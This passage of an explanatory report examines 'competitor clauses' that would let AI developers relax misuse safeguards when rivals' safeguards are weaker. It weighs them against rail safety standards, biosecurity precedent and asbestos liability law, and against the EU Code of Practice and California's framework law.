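Other industries use relative standards, but seldom in this way. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Suppose three railway signalling systems cause 1, 2 and 10 accidents a year on similar lines. If the safest represents the state of the art, a new system may cause no more than 1. A competitor clause would let its maker use the system with 10 as the baseline. Williams and colleagues observe that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

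The comparison is imperfect because a passenger can't usually make a safe train dangerous, whereas an attacker can look for the least protected AI model. A safe model therefore can't protect the public from a dangerous one the way replacing an old train protects its passengers. This supports the developers' argument that safeguards have limited value on their own, but it doesn't show that adding another poorly protected model is harmless.

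Biosecurity research is a closer precedent for the developers. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more laboratory may seem relatively low, while a new pathogen would introduce risks that are harder to accept. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, whereas AI developers would judge their own added risk, often with little information about what other developers are doing.

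The law may also hold companies responsible for harm that none of them could have prevented alone. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five different mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the cancer. Under the ordinary legal test, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, so none of the owners would be liable. Some courts therefore abandon the test in such cases and hold each owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

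This fits cases in which several AI models contribute to the same harm, such as sexual images of one person made without consent. It fits less well if the attacker used only one model, because the other developers contributed nothing to that attack. That model's developer might still argue that the attacker would have switched to a rival's model, but this counterfactual claim would need the same evidence about awareness and switching as the decision to relax the safeguards.

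A developer that removes a safeguard may be in a worse legal position than one that never had it. Introducing the safeguard showed that the developer recognised the risk, so it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues regard this as a real risk for companies but did not attempt a full legal analysis, and the legal position would vary between countries.

### What the EU code and California's law allow

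The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It distinguishes security measures, which protect the model itself, for example by preventing theft of its weights, from safety measures, which include those that stop users from getting dangerous help. According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to let developers assess security risks relative to open-weight models. This is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download.

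They found it less clear whether a developer may make the same comparison for safety risks. The code therefore does not clearly permit a company to weaken its misuse safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, and the AI Act also leaves the question open. Markus Anderljung, who co-authored the review, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, so this reading is informed, but it is not a ruling by a regulator or court.

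The allowance for security also has a practical limit, because a developer would have to show that an open-weight model is an adequate substitute for its own. If the developer's model were better at even one important step of an attack, stealing it would still give the thief an advantage.

California instead holds large developers to their own published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a developer's framework includes a promise to keep a safeguard without exceptions, removing it could break that promise. If the framework allows an adjustment whenever a rival is less careful, the developer could argue that it followed its policy. The state would then have to show that the developer had not met its own conditions, such as OpenAI's requirement to confirm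 the rival's position rigorously. This would be harder to prove if the condition were vague.
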